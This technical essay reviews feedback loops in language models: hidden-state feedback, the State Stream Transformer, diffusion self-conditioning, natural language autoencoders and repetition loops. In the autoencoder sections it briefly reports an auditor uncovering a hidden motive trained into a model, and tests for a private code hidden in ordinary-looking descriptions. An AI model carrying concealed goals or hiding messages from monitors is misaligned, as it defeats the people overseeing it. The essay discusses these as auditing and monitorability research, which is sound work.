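If a model hasn't been trained to take hidden states as input, its first layer has only received vectors from the input table. A final hidden state can differ from these in direction and length. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the model uses the same table for input and output. The hidden states (1, 0) and (40, 39) both give the first token a score 1 higher than the second, and so a probability of 0.73. The first layer has received (1, 0) before, because it is the first token's input vector, but (40,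 39) is 56 times as long and points almost midway between the two token vectors.

The Coconut paper notes that the model's final normalisation keeps hidden states from becoming too large, but they can still be the wrong length for an input. A vector of 4,096 numbers with a typical size of 1 has length 64, whereas an input vector with the same number of entries, typically 0.02 in size, has length 1.3. A pre-norm layer adds its result to the unscaled input, so it changes the direction of an overlong input much less than usual. The mismatch will vary between models, and it is unclear whether length or direction matters more. Training can adapt the layers to the new inputs, and *MIRAGE* also allows for a projection that maps hidden states into the space of input vectors.

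### The State Stream Transformer

Aviss (2025), in *State Stream Transformer (SST)*, tried a gentler form of feedback on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with its weights frozen. Each of the 32 layers keeps its own output from the previous step. At the next step, after attention and before the feed-forward network, the layer blends a little of it into the current vector h:

h ← (1 − α)h + α Norm(C)

C is the stored output and α is the blending strength. The feed-forward network then runs on the blend, and the layer's new output replaces C.

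The size of the carried part relative to the ordinary part depends on the length of h as well as on the strength α. With 4,096 numbers and no further scaling, Norm(C) has length 64. At α = 0.027, the carried part therefore has length 1.7, which is 18 per cent of the ordinary part if h has length 10 but only 1.8 per cent if h has length 100. Since the residual stream usually grows with depth, the same α probably disturbs early layers much more than late ones.

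At a strength of 50 per cent, the output immediately collapsed into repetition. Aviss found the most interesting behaviour between 1.3 and 4 per cent, and usually the best performance at 2.7 per cent. At 1.5 per cent, a request for a pun produced "Why did did the coffee bean go to the doctor?" The output was less stable when a prompt asked the model to examine how it feels for its mind to think. At 1.3 per cent, the answer had many doubled words but finished. At 1.56 per cent, the doubling spread and the text did not recover, and at 2.7 per cent the word "pause" soon repeated endlessly.

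Aviss calls repetition that fills the rest of the context window an "attractor state". Some runs in the experiments did not leave this state. Aviss did not displace the state or map the starting points that lead to it, so the experiments do not show whether nearby states move toward it.

Extra passes made the text fluent again. In each extra pass, the model runs the current token through all its layers again and updates the carried states, without adding a token or changing the attention cache. With four extra passes at 2.7 per cent, the model answered the introspective prompt coherently. Aviss infers that the hidden states had been developing usefully but needed more time before the next token.

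Extra passes may also help by removing the state carried from the previous position. That state helped to choose the current token, so blending it in may make the model choose the same token again, which would produce doubled words. After one extra pass, C comes from the current token instead. Under the blending rule, a 2.7 per cent share of the previous token's state would then fall to 0.07 per cent if the layers added nothing. Removing the carried state can't be the whole explanation, because at 3.7 per cent the text still broke down with one extra pass. The layers were never trained on a blend of any kind, including one with the token's own state.

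### Metacognition or disturbed activations

Some broken outputs included remarks about confusion, stuttering or being pulled away. Aviss reads these as metacognition, which he defines as observable processing about the model's own processing, and sets aside the question of consciousness. As a control, Aviss forced similar repetitions on the ordinary model, which carried on without commenting on them. Aviss concludes that repetition alone did not cause the remarks, but allows that some other pattern of repetition might.

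A simpler explanation is that blending disturbs the activations, the disturbance produces odd text, and the model continues that text in keeping with the prompt. The prompt described the model as a highly experimental AI whose training patterns lie, and even the ordinary model wrote about disorientation and conflicting thoughts in response. In a text on that theme, a run of doubled words could lead to a remark about confusion. The control doesn't exclude this explanation, because it forced repetitions into the text without disturbing the activations.

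A better control would replace each carried state with one from an unrelated text, rescaled to disturb the layer by the same amount. If remarks about stuttering were still as common at the same rate of repetition, they would not depend on continuity with the model's own earlier state. Lys and colleagues used random noise in a similar way to test whether the direction of their loop's effect mattered. A second test would give the ordinary model the stuttering text up to just before the first remark. If the same remark appeared in its output, the text alone would be enough to explain it. The metacognitive reading would gain support if, on prompts that don't invite introspection, the blended model's output mentioned a disturbance before the text showed anything unusual, and did so more often than under a sham blend.

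The benchmark gains are also weaker than they look. On ARC-Challenge, the ordinary model scored 86.86 per cent, and the blended model with two extra passes answered 1,012 of 1,172 questions correctly, or 86.35 per cent. Aviss then retried only the 160 wrong answers with four extra passes and reported 91.04 per cent. Aviss argues that a retry gives the same deterministic process more time and is not a second guess. However, retrying only wrong answers cannot lower the score, and random guesses among four options would have corrected about 40 of them. The retries corrected 57, more than guessing would, but Aviss did not test how many right answers four extra passes would have made wrong. The school mathematics result has the same problem. The first attempt scored 83 per cent, below the 84.5 per cent published for the ordinary model with worked examples in its prompt, and retries raised the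 score to 89 per cent.

### What training changed

In *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2*, Aviss (2026) trained the mechanism into Gemma 3 27B using 6,579 worked mathematics problems. This second version learns a separate blending strength for each number in the vector at each layer. The strengths started near 2.7 per cent and ended between 2.4 and 3.5 per cent. According to the paper, the untrained first version needed several passes per token just to produce coherent text.

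With one pass per token, the trained model repeated itself about as much as a version fine-tuned on the same data without blending. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, 11.2 per cent of its sentences were repeats, compared with 11.1 per cent without blending. With four passes per token, the figure rose to 17.0 per cent, and the number of answers caught in loops rose from 6 to 26. This fits the disturbance explanation, because training had prepared the layers for one blended pass, not four. In a version whose blending strengths started at about 5.8 per cent, repetition was still 23.1 per cent after training, compared with 11.6 per cent for the main model under the same test procedure.

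Accuracy also fell with more passes when Aviss applied them to every question, from 55.1 per cent with one pass to about 47 per cent with two or three and 42.9 per cent with four. The model without blending scored 46.0 per cent. The paper's headline result of 61.1 per cent comes from an oracle that checks the model's answer after each pass, up to four, and stops as soon as it is correct.

Differences between runs make that result hard to attribute to deeper computation. Aviss ran the one-pass model twice, grouping the questions into different batches. Tiny rounding differences led to 101 correct answers in one run and 109 in the other, and 36 questions were right in only one run. An oracle choosing between these two runs would get 123 questions right, or 62.1 per cent, without a second pass.

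The second paper also describes the model as moving between attractor regions. Aviss compared the 1,024 largest entries of the hidden state after one and four passes, at the first ten generated tokens. The two sets were almost identical at 86 per cent of the measured points and differed sharply at the rest. The sharp changes often altered the predicted token. But a large change followed by stability doesn't establish an attractor, and Aviss states that the recurrence does not converge to a fixed point. The two sets differed sharply at the first generated token on all 198 questions, which may be because the first pass there had no carried state to blend in and the second did.

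### Self-conditioning in diffusion models

A continuous diffusion language model generates a whole text at once. It starts with a random vector at every position and removes the noise over many steps. In ELF, the main model family in this research, the vectors become words only at the end. At each step the model estimates the clean text, and the program moves the noisy text partway toward that estimate. Self-conditioning gives the estimate back to the model at the next step:

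x(k) = X(z(k−1), t(k), x(k−1))

Here x is the estimate, z is the noisy text and t is the stage of denoising. The model trains with this feedback, which generally improves its text.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models*, found that the feedback also causes repetition. When ELF-B, the most repetitive of the three ELF models they tested, generated text without a prompt, an average of 7.28 per cent of the four-word sequences in a text had already appeared in it. By this measure, 90 per cent of its texts were more repetitive than 95 per cent of BBC news articles. One text about designing a logo contained "button on the top" eight times.

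Stronger feedback produced more repetition. When the researchers multiplied the returned estimate by 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, repetition was 0.4, 1.6, 4.6 and 6.8 per cent respectively. With no feedback it was 0.1 per cent, but the grammar score fell from 80 to 52 because the model had learned to depend on its previous estimate. A separate model trained without self-conditioning also produced almost no repetition. Running ELF-B for 128 steps instead of 64 doubled its repetition to 15.3 per cent.

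### The frozen-loop test

To test whether the feedback settles, Zhang and colleagues stopped generation 85 per cent of the way through and held the noisy text and denoising stage fixed. They averaged the model's estimate over all positions to get one vector u, fed u back in at every position, and averaged the new estimate to get the next u. They repeated this 200 times for 100 texts with each of five random seeds. The mean relative residual fell from 0.116 to about 0.00009, which is strong evidence that this reduced loop comes very close to a fixed point.

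They also approximated the feedback's Jacobian by shifting the estimate slightly in one direction at all positions and recording the average change in the output. By repeatedly multiplying by this Jacobian, the researchers found the direction that shrinks most slowly, called the leading mode, and then searched for the next slowest. The gain, which is the factor by which one pass multiplies a displacement, stayed below 1 even for the leading mode, as the Jacobian test requires for an attractor.

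| Share of denoising completed | Repetition in the current estimate | Leading gain divided by second gain |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.2% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 7.5% | 1.06 |
| 60% | 10.1% | 1.67 |
| 70% | 11.3% | 2.41 |
| 80% | 11.6% | 3.04 |
| 90% | 11.7% | 2.95 |

Late in denoising, displacements along the leading mode fade much more slowly than those in other directions. If the leading mode has a gain of 0.9 and another direction has a gain of 0.3, three passes leave 73 per cent of a displacement along the leading mode and 3 per cent along the other direction. The loop then approaches its fixed point almost in a straight line. A steady push also builds up more in a direction where displacements fade slowly. If each pass adds 0.1, the displacement settles at 1.0 with a gain of 0.9, but at 0.14 with a gain of 0.3. A small bias toward repetition at every step could build up in this way.

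The dominant mode may help maintain or increase repetition, but the table gives little reason to think it starts the repetition. Repetition had already reached 7.5 per cent halfway through, when the dominant mode barely stood out from the second.

### Steering away from repetition

Zhang and colleagues tested the feedback's role by changing its direction. They generated 4,096 texts and averaged the feedback separately for the most and least repetitive quarters. They took the difference between the two averages as the repetition direction, then subtracted a fixed amount of it from the feedback at every step. In ELF-B, repetition fell from 7.28 to 4.48 per cent and the grammar score stayed near 80, but the texts as a set became less similar to human writing, with the similarity score falling from 23.6 to 19.7.

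Subtracting the repetition direction lowered repetition from 7.2 per cent without steering to 4.5 per cent. An equally large step in a random direction raised it to 8.6 per cent, and a direction computed after shuffling the repetition scores among the texts raised it to 7.8 per cent. The reduction is therefore unlikely to be a general effect of disturbing the feedback. The method also reduced repetition in two other diffusion models, LangFlow and Plaid, with a direction estimated separately for each.

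This is good evidence that the feedback contains a direction that affects repetition. The evidence linking that direction to the attractor is weaker. The cosine similarity between the repetition direction and the leading mode was between 0.45 and 0.56, far above the 0.04 expected for random directions but well below 1. Steering along the leading mode itself reduced repetition less consistently. A direction computed from repetitive and non-repetitive texts could also reduce repetition without any attractor, just as subtracting an average computed from toxic sentences makes a model's text less toxic.

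### What the frozen loop leaves out

In real generation, the noisy text changes at every step and depends on the estimates that the frozen test feeds back. The denoising stage also advances, and ELF's usual sampler adds fresh noise at each step. The fixed point can therefore move before the loop reaches it. The loop also has fewer steps to reach it, about ten after the 85 per cent mark of a 64-step run, compared with 200 in the test.

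Averaging over positions removes word order, so u can't show which phrase repeats or where. The frozen loop could therefore settle at a vector typical of repetitive text without reproducing the process that repeats a particular phrase. Each loop also started only from the feedback captured in its own run, so the test doesn't show how large the basin of attraction is or whether other starting points lead to a different end state.

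Measurements of full generation suggest that most of the movement is in directions other than the leading mode and the repetition direction. Zhang and colleagues identified the main direction in which the averaged estimate drifted from step to step over the last third of denoising. Its cosine similarity was 0.15 with the leading mode and 0.09 with the repetition direction.

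## Turning activations into text and back

In one round trip, a natural language autoencoder turns an activation into an English description and then rebuilds the activation from the description alone. In the main experiments, the rebuilt activations recover 60 to 80 per cent of the variation among the originals, but they can recover almost as much when nearly every claim in the description is false. A good score on one round trip also doesn't show how much of the original activation would remain after ten.

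### Inserting an activation into a prompt

Turning an activation into text needs no training. In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) ran Llama 2 70B Chat on a text and copied one of its activations. They then gave the same model a second prompt that asked for a summary of a message but had five placeholder tokens where the message should be. At layer 3, they replaced the placeholders' vectors with the copied activation and let the model write its summary. The copied activation usually came from a different layer, so the method relies on the layers of the residual stream representing content in similar ways.

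Some of the summary may come from what the model tends to write rather than from the activation. Given an activation that represents Mount Everest, the model might write that Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction, even though the activation contained only the name. The researchers therefore compute each word's probability with and without the activation, keeping the preceding words the same. If the difference is near zero, the preceding words were enough to predict the word.

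In a test on text-based games, the model had to choose between two possible states of an object, such as open or closed, from an activation at the object's last mention. It chose correctly 60 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the layer, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. A simple classifier trained on 100 labelled examples did about as well. Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced at about the same time, also transforms activations and patches them into a prompt for a model to decode.

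These methods describe an activation in text but don't convert the text back into an activation. If researchers don't already know what the activation contains, they have no general way to check the description against it.

### Closing the circle

In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a method that adds the return journey. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models on the activations h of a third, the target model:

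z = AV(h), ĥ = AR(z)

The activation verbalizer AV starts as a copy of the target model. It receives h in place of one token's input vector in a fixed prompt and writes a description z, which is a few short paragraphs long. The activation reconstructor AR is a copy of the target's layers up to the one h came from. It reads only z, and a learned linear map turns its last vector into the reconstruction ĥ.

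The program makes h much longer than an ordinary input vector before inserting it. The extra length may help here, although it is a drawback when a loop feeds hidden states into an untrained model. The researchers suspect that it lets the activation pass almost unchanged through the early layers to ones that can interpret it.

Training reduces the squared distance between h and ĥ. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer uses reinforcement learning because gradients cannot pass back through the discrete words it outputs. It samples several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those with smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

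This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. In early experiments, some runs ended in garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. To prevent this, the researchers added a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads a snippet of text, without seeing the activation, and guesses which features a language model would use to predict the next word. The verbalizer and reconstructor first train on these guesses. A penalty then keeps the verbalizer's wording close to the style it learned from them.

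### How much of the activation survives

The standard score is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

E is the average over many activations and h̄ is the mean activation. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, always returning the mean scores 0, and scores can be negative.

FVE is stricter than cosine similarity because it measures deviations from the mean. Suppose the activations are (10, 1) and (10, −1). A reconstructor that always returned their mean, (10, 0), would have a cosine similarity of 0.995 with each activation but an FVE of 0, because it would reproduce none of the difference between them.

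After the warm start, FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4. Full training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size takes longer. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

FVE gives more weight to directions in which activations vary a lot, so a description can omit a small but important piece of content without lowering FVE much. In a closely related system for Qwen3-8B, a simple classifier could identify the first digit of a two-digit arithmetic answer from the activation every time, but only 52 per cent of the descriptions contained that digit.

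### Checks on the descriptions

The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code inside ordinary-looking English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly each time, so the reconstructor seems to rely mainly on the descriptions' meaning rather than their exact form.

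In another test, the researchers edited a description to see whether the target model's behaviour would change. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it. At the end of that line, the verbalizer's descriptions already mentioned a rabbit, the model's usual rhyme. They replaced the words about rabbits with equivalents about mice, rebuilt vectors from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

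Entirely replacing the activation with the vector from the edited description did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. The same replacement did change it in Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier work had located rhyme planning. Whether a rebuilt vector that scores well can replace the original may therefore depend on the layer.

In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), these descriptions helped an automated auditor find a hidden motive that a version of Haiku 3.5 had been trained to have. Without access to the training data, the auditor found the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts when it could read the descriptions, and in under 3 per cent when it had only other tools. But the descriptions also contain many invented details, and Anthropic advises reading them for recurring themes and confirming any finding by other means.

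Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims in descriptions stayed about the same throughout training, although training should gradually remove such claims if they harm reconstruction. They did find some sign of this pressure when they deleted individual claims. Deleting a true claim raised the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was noisy.

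### Starting from false descriptions

A 2026 robustness study on Qwen2.5-7B used Anthropic's released code but altered the guesses in the warm start. One version added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to each of Claude's guesses. The verbalizer learned to repeat the sentence, but reinforcement learning removed it completely before round 100 of 780. In another version, Claude wrote a love of Carthage into the guesses themselves. The share of descriptions mentioning Carthage fell to 9 per cent within 100 rounds and 0.6 per cent within 200. The descriptions have a length limit, so words that don't help the reconstructor take up space that other words could use.

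False claims were much harder to remove. In the main experiment, the researchers told Claude to make every statement false. For a passage about a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that arpilleras came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. The researchers then trained the autoencoder as usual and compared it with one that had a normal warm start.

| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
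|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Here, a claim is plausible if it is true of the text. The researchers avoid the word "true" because a claim that is correct about the text may still misdescribe the model's computation. To measure plausibility, they collected descriptions for 1,000 new texts and had Claude Opus 4.8 split each description into claims and score every claim from 0 to 1.

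After full training, the autoencoder with the false start reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one, although 99.3 per cent of its claims were implausible. Training also made the normal version's claims less plausible, even as its FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw no such decline in their Claude models, but the quality of the writing did fall during training. Worse writing may also explain part of the decline in Qwen, because the judge gave nonsensical claims a score of 0.

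The researchers point out that they tested one small and fairly old model with 20,000 training documents, a fifth of the number Anthropic used for the same model. Their descriptions were also much less plausible than those of Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6, in which 64 per cent of claims about a text's theme, 28 per cent of claims about named entities and 24 per cent of claims about details were plausible. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE, 0.61, so a higher FVE doesn't imply more accurate descriptions. The results for Qwen may not carry over to larger models, but they show that training for reconstruction can succeed without producing true descriptions.

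### How a false description can work

The researchers offer two explanations, the first being that a few accurate details are enough for reconstruction. Even when told to lie, Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the trained verbalizer often did too. Earlier work had found that reconstruction depends mostly on the final paragraph of a description, which deals with the last token. The researchers tested this by training an autoencoder using only the last paragraph of each normal guess in the warm start. It reached an FVE of 0.67, close to the full version's 0.70.

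The figure of 99.3 per cent is therefore easy to misread, because a description can contain useful facts even when almost every claim in it is false. For example, a claim that quotes the last word correctly but wrongly predicts what follows can count as implausible, even though the quoted word gives the reconstructor information.

A high FVE can partly reflect recovered text, because a few words of nearby text can account for much of an activation. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that received only the last 12 tokens of the text and no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64. An autoencoder that read the activations at 12 consecutive positions reached about 0.8. The longest passage its descriptions copied from the text averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version.

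A similar problem affects activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about activations. According to *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, many of their apparent successes may come from paraphrasing text near the activation, without reading any deeper internal state.

The other explanation is that the false claims follow regular patterns that the reconstructor can learn. Suppose a verbalizer always wrote "cat" for activations about dogs and "dog" for activations about cats. These claims would be false, but a reconstructor trained with it could swap the words back and lose no information. The real patterns are probably looser. For example, an invented detail may belong to roughly the right topic.

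Both explanations may be correct. The experiment with last paragraphs supports the first, but it used a normal warm start, so it doesn't show how much the false descriptions depend on quoted words. Removing the quotations from those descriptions and measuring how much FVE drops would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Identifying an activation is not explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests whether a description contains enough information to pick out an activation, not whether it is true. They imagine a description with two claims, first that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and second that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough to pick out the activation, deleting the second does not make the reconstruction worse. Replacing the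 second with a false account of the state's purpose matters to the test only if the new words change the rebuilt vector.

The evidence from deleted claims does not answer this objection. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so deleting them did not test statements about what the model was doing with that text. False claims related to the text mattered more to reconstruction than unrelated false claims. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the reconstructor responds to how closely a claim relates to the text, not to whether it is true.

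The couplet experiment is a better reply, because editing the description changed the model's behaviour in the expected direction. Šekrst and Geld accept that this links the activation to the output, but note that the evidence comes from the intervention, not the reconstruction score. An intervention also may not settle what the activation represents. In another experiment, a system prompt offered Opus 4.6 a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions, and steering with the resulting difference vector, produced more odd numbers. The vector might represent a belief about the reward, or only the instruction in the prompt.

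Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether one released autoencoder could match descriptions to activations and whether it could tell true descriptions from false ones. In each comparison, the reconstructor turned two descriptions into vectors, and the description whose vector was closer to the original activation won. A description of the right activation beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Against rivals that differed only in a single false claim, it won 60.2 per cent of the time, averaged over conversations (standard error 6.7 points), which is hard to distinguish from guessing.

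This fits the argument, but the test assumes that the verbalizer's own description is true. If the claim changed in the rival description was already false, both descriptions were false, and a result near 50 per cent would be unsurprising. These autoencoders often invent details, so this could explain much of the result.

Bazzani and Mossing give more direct evidence that descriptions can become less useful even as reconstruction improves. They tested whether descriptions revealed the historical period of a book and a plausible method behind the model's answer to a maths problem. Both scores rose during the first 100 rounds of training and then fell, while reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that information more useful for rebuilding the vector can replace information useful to a reader.

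They also rewarded true claims directly. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Adding the reward only for a final 50 rounds made checkable claims considerably more accurate, with no clear loss on most other tests. But a judge can only reward claims it can check, and claims about the model's own processing are the hardest to check.

### Repeating the round trip

A brief search found no experiment that repeats these round trips, so what would survive them is unknown.

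The verbalizer, AV, turns an activation h into text, and AR turns the text back into an activation, so one trip around the loop would be G(h) = AR(AV(h)). Training reduces the distance between h and G(h), which is how far the first trip moves the activation, as it does in autoencoders whose output images are fed back in. But the second trip starts from a rebuilt activation, and the verbalizer trains only on real ones.

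Two made-up maps show why the first score doesn't predict the later ones. Suppose activations vary equally in ten independent directions. The first map is a projection that leaves seven of them unchanged and sets each of the other three to its mean. The second keeps all ten but shrinks every deviation from the mean to 0.8 of its size. The table compares the original activation with the vector after each number of trips.

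| Trips | FVE of the projection | FVE of the shrinking map |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The projection loses 30 per cent of the variance on the first trip and nothing after that, since the three directions are already at their average, so its FVE stays at 0.70. The shrinking map leaves an error of only 0.2 of each deviation on the first trip, which gives an FVE of 1 − 0.2², or 0.96. After ten trips only 0.8^10, or 0.11, of each deviation remains, so the error is 0.89 of each deviation and the FVE is 0.20. Because this map is a contraction, repeating it would eventually bring every activation to the mean.

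A real autoencoder could behave like either. Suppose the verbalizer always gives the same description of the same vector, and the reconstructor returns the average of all activations with that description. If the verbalizer also gives this average the same description, the loop reaches a fixed point after one trip, much as the projection does.

The actual verbalizer samples its words at random, so it can describe the same activation in different ways and give different activations the same description. The reconstruction with the smallest expected error is an average over all the activations that might have produced the description. That average usually lies closer to the overall mean than the original activation does, so repeated trips could keep shrinking the differences between activations. Rescaling each vector to a standard length before the next trip might not prevent this, because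 the vectors could still turn toward the mean's direction.

Invented details might also build up. If the description of a text about Korean history named the wrong king, the rebuilt vector could represent that king, and the next description might repeat the error or add to it. The topic could stay the same while the details kept changing, so that the loop never settled on one vector. FVE alone would not be enough to tell this from a drift toward the mean, because both lower the score. Comparing runs that start from different activations would help, since their vectors should become more similar if the loop is moving them all toward the mean.

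## Repetition when a model continues its own text

Ordinary text generation is the most common feedback loop, and models sometimes get stuck repeating the same phrase or paragraph. A phrase usually becomes more probable once it has appeared a few times, which explains why the repetition continues but not why it starts.

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, say that a text has entered a cycle of length n if, from some position T onward, every token equals the one n places later:

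w(t) = w(t+n) for all t ≥ T

The state of the loop map includes the whole text, which grows at every step, so this repetition isn't quite a limit cycle. Under greedy decoding, a state could recur exactly only after repeated text had filled a limited context window, and experiments usually stop much sooner. Mahaut and Franzon gave Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, the openings of 16,000 human-written sentences and greedily generated up to 300 tokens from each. The model began to repeat itself in 82 per cent of cases.

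According to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025), Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to repetition in 2019 by showing that low sampling temperatures can produce generic, repetitive text. They proposed top-p sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of about p. In 2022, Jin Xu and colleagues found that the probability of repeating a sequence rises with each repetition, an effect known as self-reinforcement.

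### How a phrase raises its own probability

Suppose the text so far is ABCAB. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains how two attention heads in different layers can predict C. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the next position, so the vector at C records that B came before it. In the later layer, an induction head at the second B attends to C because of that record, and raises C's score. After the model writes C, the same two heads raise the score of A, which followed the first C, and the cycle continues.

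This mechanism also works on unfamiliar sequences because, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes, it doesn't depend on word pairs memorised in training. It also helps a model continue a pattern from examples in its prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) gives causal evidence that induction heads produce this ability in small attention-only models, but only correlational evidence for larger models.

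Each repetition gives the induction head another matching position. If this triples the odds of continuing the phrase each time, a starting probability of 0.20 rises to 0.43, 0.69, 0.87 and then 0.95. Once the probability passes one half, greedy decoding always continues the phrase.

### Why a loop starts

Copying requires something to copy, so another cause must produce the first repetition. Pipis and colleagues looked for one in open reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. They gave the models competition mathematics problems and counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens occurred at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 per cent of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the teacher model it had learned to imitate, looped in only 4 per cent. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop as rarely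 as the teacher, so the researchers attribute much of the looping to errors in learning.

Such an error can cause a loop. Suppose the teacher takes the correct next step with probability 0.7 and restates an earlier fact with probability 0.3. If the student cannot tell the correct step from four wrong ones, training leads it to give each of the five a probability of 0.14. Restating the fact still has a probability of 0.3, so greedy decoding chooses it. If the student then faces the same choice, it restates the fact again.

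Pipis and colleagues reproduced this in an 85-million-parameter transformer trained on walks through a graph. At a junction, the model had to choose the right branch out of five or go back to the start, and under greedy decoding it often went back and forth. Its probability of going back stayed roughly constant however long this lasted. The researchers then trained another version on data in which one walk in a thousand only looped, and its probability of going back rose toward 1 as the loop continued. So a loop can start and persist without self-reinforcement, which the researchers call a catalyst, and a little repetitive training data can be enough to add it.

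In another experiment, all five branches were equally good choices, but the model kept preferring the same ones. On consecutive visits to the junction, its top choice was the same 80 per cent of the time, and its second choice was the same 60 per cent of the time. Greedy decoding never selects the second choice, so the model could not have copied that preference from its own output.

These are small models on an artificial task, but one test on real models supports the same view. The researchers had QwQ-32B continue, with greedy decoding, a text that OpenThinker3-1.5B had written up to the start of a loop. The larger model made progress and did not loop, so the text alone was not enough to cause the repetition.

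### The same repetition from different causes

Mahaut and Franzon tested whether identical repetitions always involve the same internal process. They took the phrases that Pythia-1.4B had repeated after natural text and wrote each one twice in a new prompt without that text. The model continued the same cycle in every case. Its confidence was high from the start after natural text, but in the new prompts it began low and rose sharply at about the second cycle. Part of this difference comes from the design, because they kept only natural prompts that led to repetition, while nothing in the new prompts made the phrase's first appearance predictable.

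They also translated each attention head's output into token scores and compared the score of the next token in the cycle with that of the most probable alternative. Two heads favoured the cycle both after natural text and in the new prompts, but they peaked about two cycles later after natural text. This fits the idea that the loop begins for another reason and copying later sustains it. A third head favoured the cycle mainly after natural text, and a fourth mainly in the new prompts. The researchers did not switch any heads off, so these results show which heads' outputs favour the repetition but not whether the repetition depends on those heads.

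### Switching off neurons and heads

Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, changed the components suspected of causing repetition. In four models with about 2 to 3 billion parameters, they compared the activity of individual feed-forward units, or neurons, during the 30 tokens before and after repetition began, and selected the neurons whose activity rose most. On its own, this selection cannot show that the neurons cause repetition, because a neuron that merely detects repeated text would also become more active.

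They then set these neurons to zero from the start of the repetition in 100 new texts per model. This removed the repetition from up to 25 per cent of the texts, or 35 per cent with the best settings, which was more than switching off random neurons did. In texts that did not repeat, increasing the neurons' activity caused repetition, and so did increasing the activity of random neurons, though less often. Some repetition may therefore be a general result of disturbing the activations, which could also plausibly explain the doubled words in Aviss's first experiments.

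Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, compared repetition neurons with induction heads in Llama 3.1 8B. Switching off the 3 per cent of heads that most strongly matched earlier text sharply reduced repetition, but switching off random heads also reduced it somewhat, and removing more induction heads brought some of it back. Switching off induction heads also lowered the model's recall on new instances of a pattern by 53 to 77 percentage points when the prompt contained ten examples. Switching off repetition neurons in the middle layers reduced repetition too, but lowered recall by at most 7 points. Induction heads therefore contribute to repetition, but they are hard to remove without impairing the model's ability to learn patterns from its prompt.

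### Hidden states before and during a loop

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studies loops in reasoning models using LoopBench, a set of 700 problems chosen to provoke loops. It distinguishes statement loops, which repeat sentences, from numerical loops, which repeat digits. Its measurements of model internals come mainly from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B.

When a loop began, the model's uncertainty about the next token fell almost to zero. As the loop continued, the cosine similarity between hidden states at the same token in successive cycles approached 1, and the distance between them fell almost to zero. Simple classifiers could tell looping states from normal ones with more than 99 per cent accuracy.

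These results don't show that a collapse of the hidden states caused the loop. A hidden state depends on the text before it, so when the same sentences repeatedly precede the same token, the states should become similar whatever started the repetition. A useful control would paste the repeated text into a prompt and measure the states there. If they matched the states from the loop, the similarity would come from the text.

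The period before exact repetition is more informative. Duan and colleagues averaged the last-layer states over each sentence and grouped the averages into 200 clusters. The averages began to cycle through the same few clusters while the wording still varied. They call this a "semantic attractor", but did not test whether the states return after being displaced. The sentences already had similar meanings, such as proposals to try a different approach, so comparing the sentences themselves might have revealed the pattern just as early.

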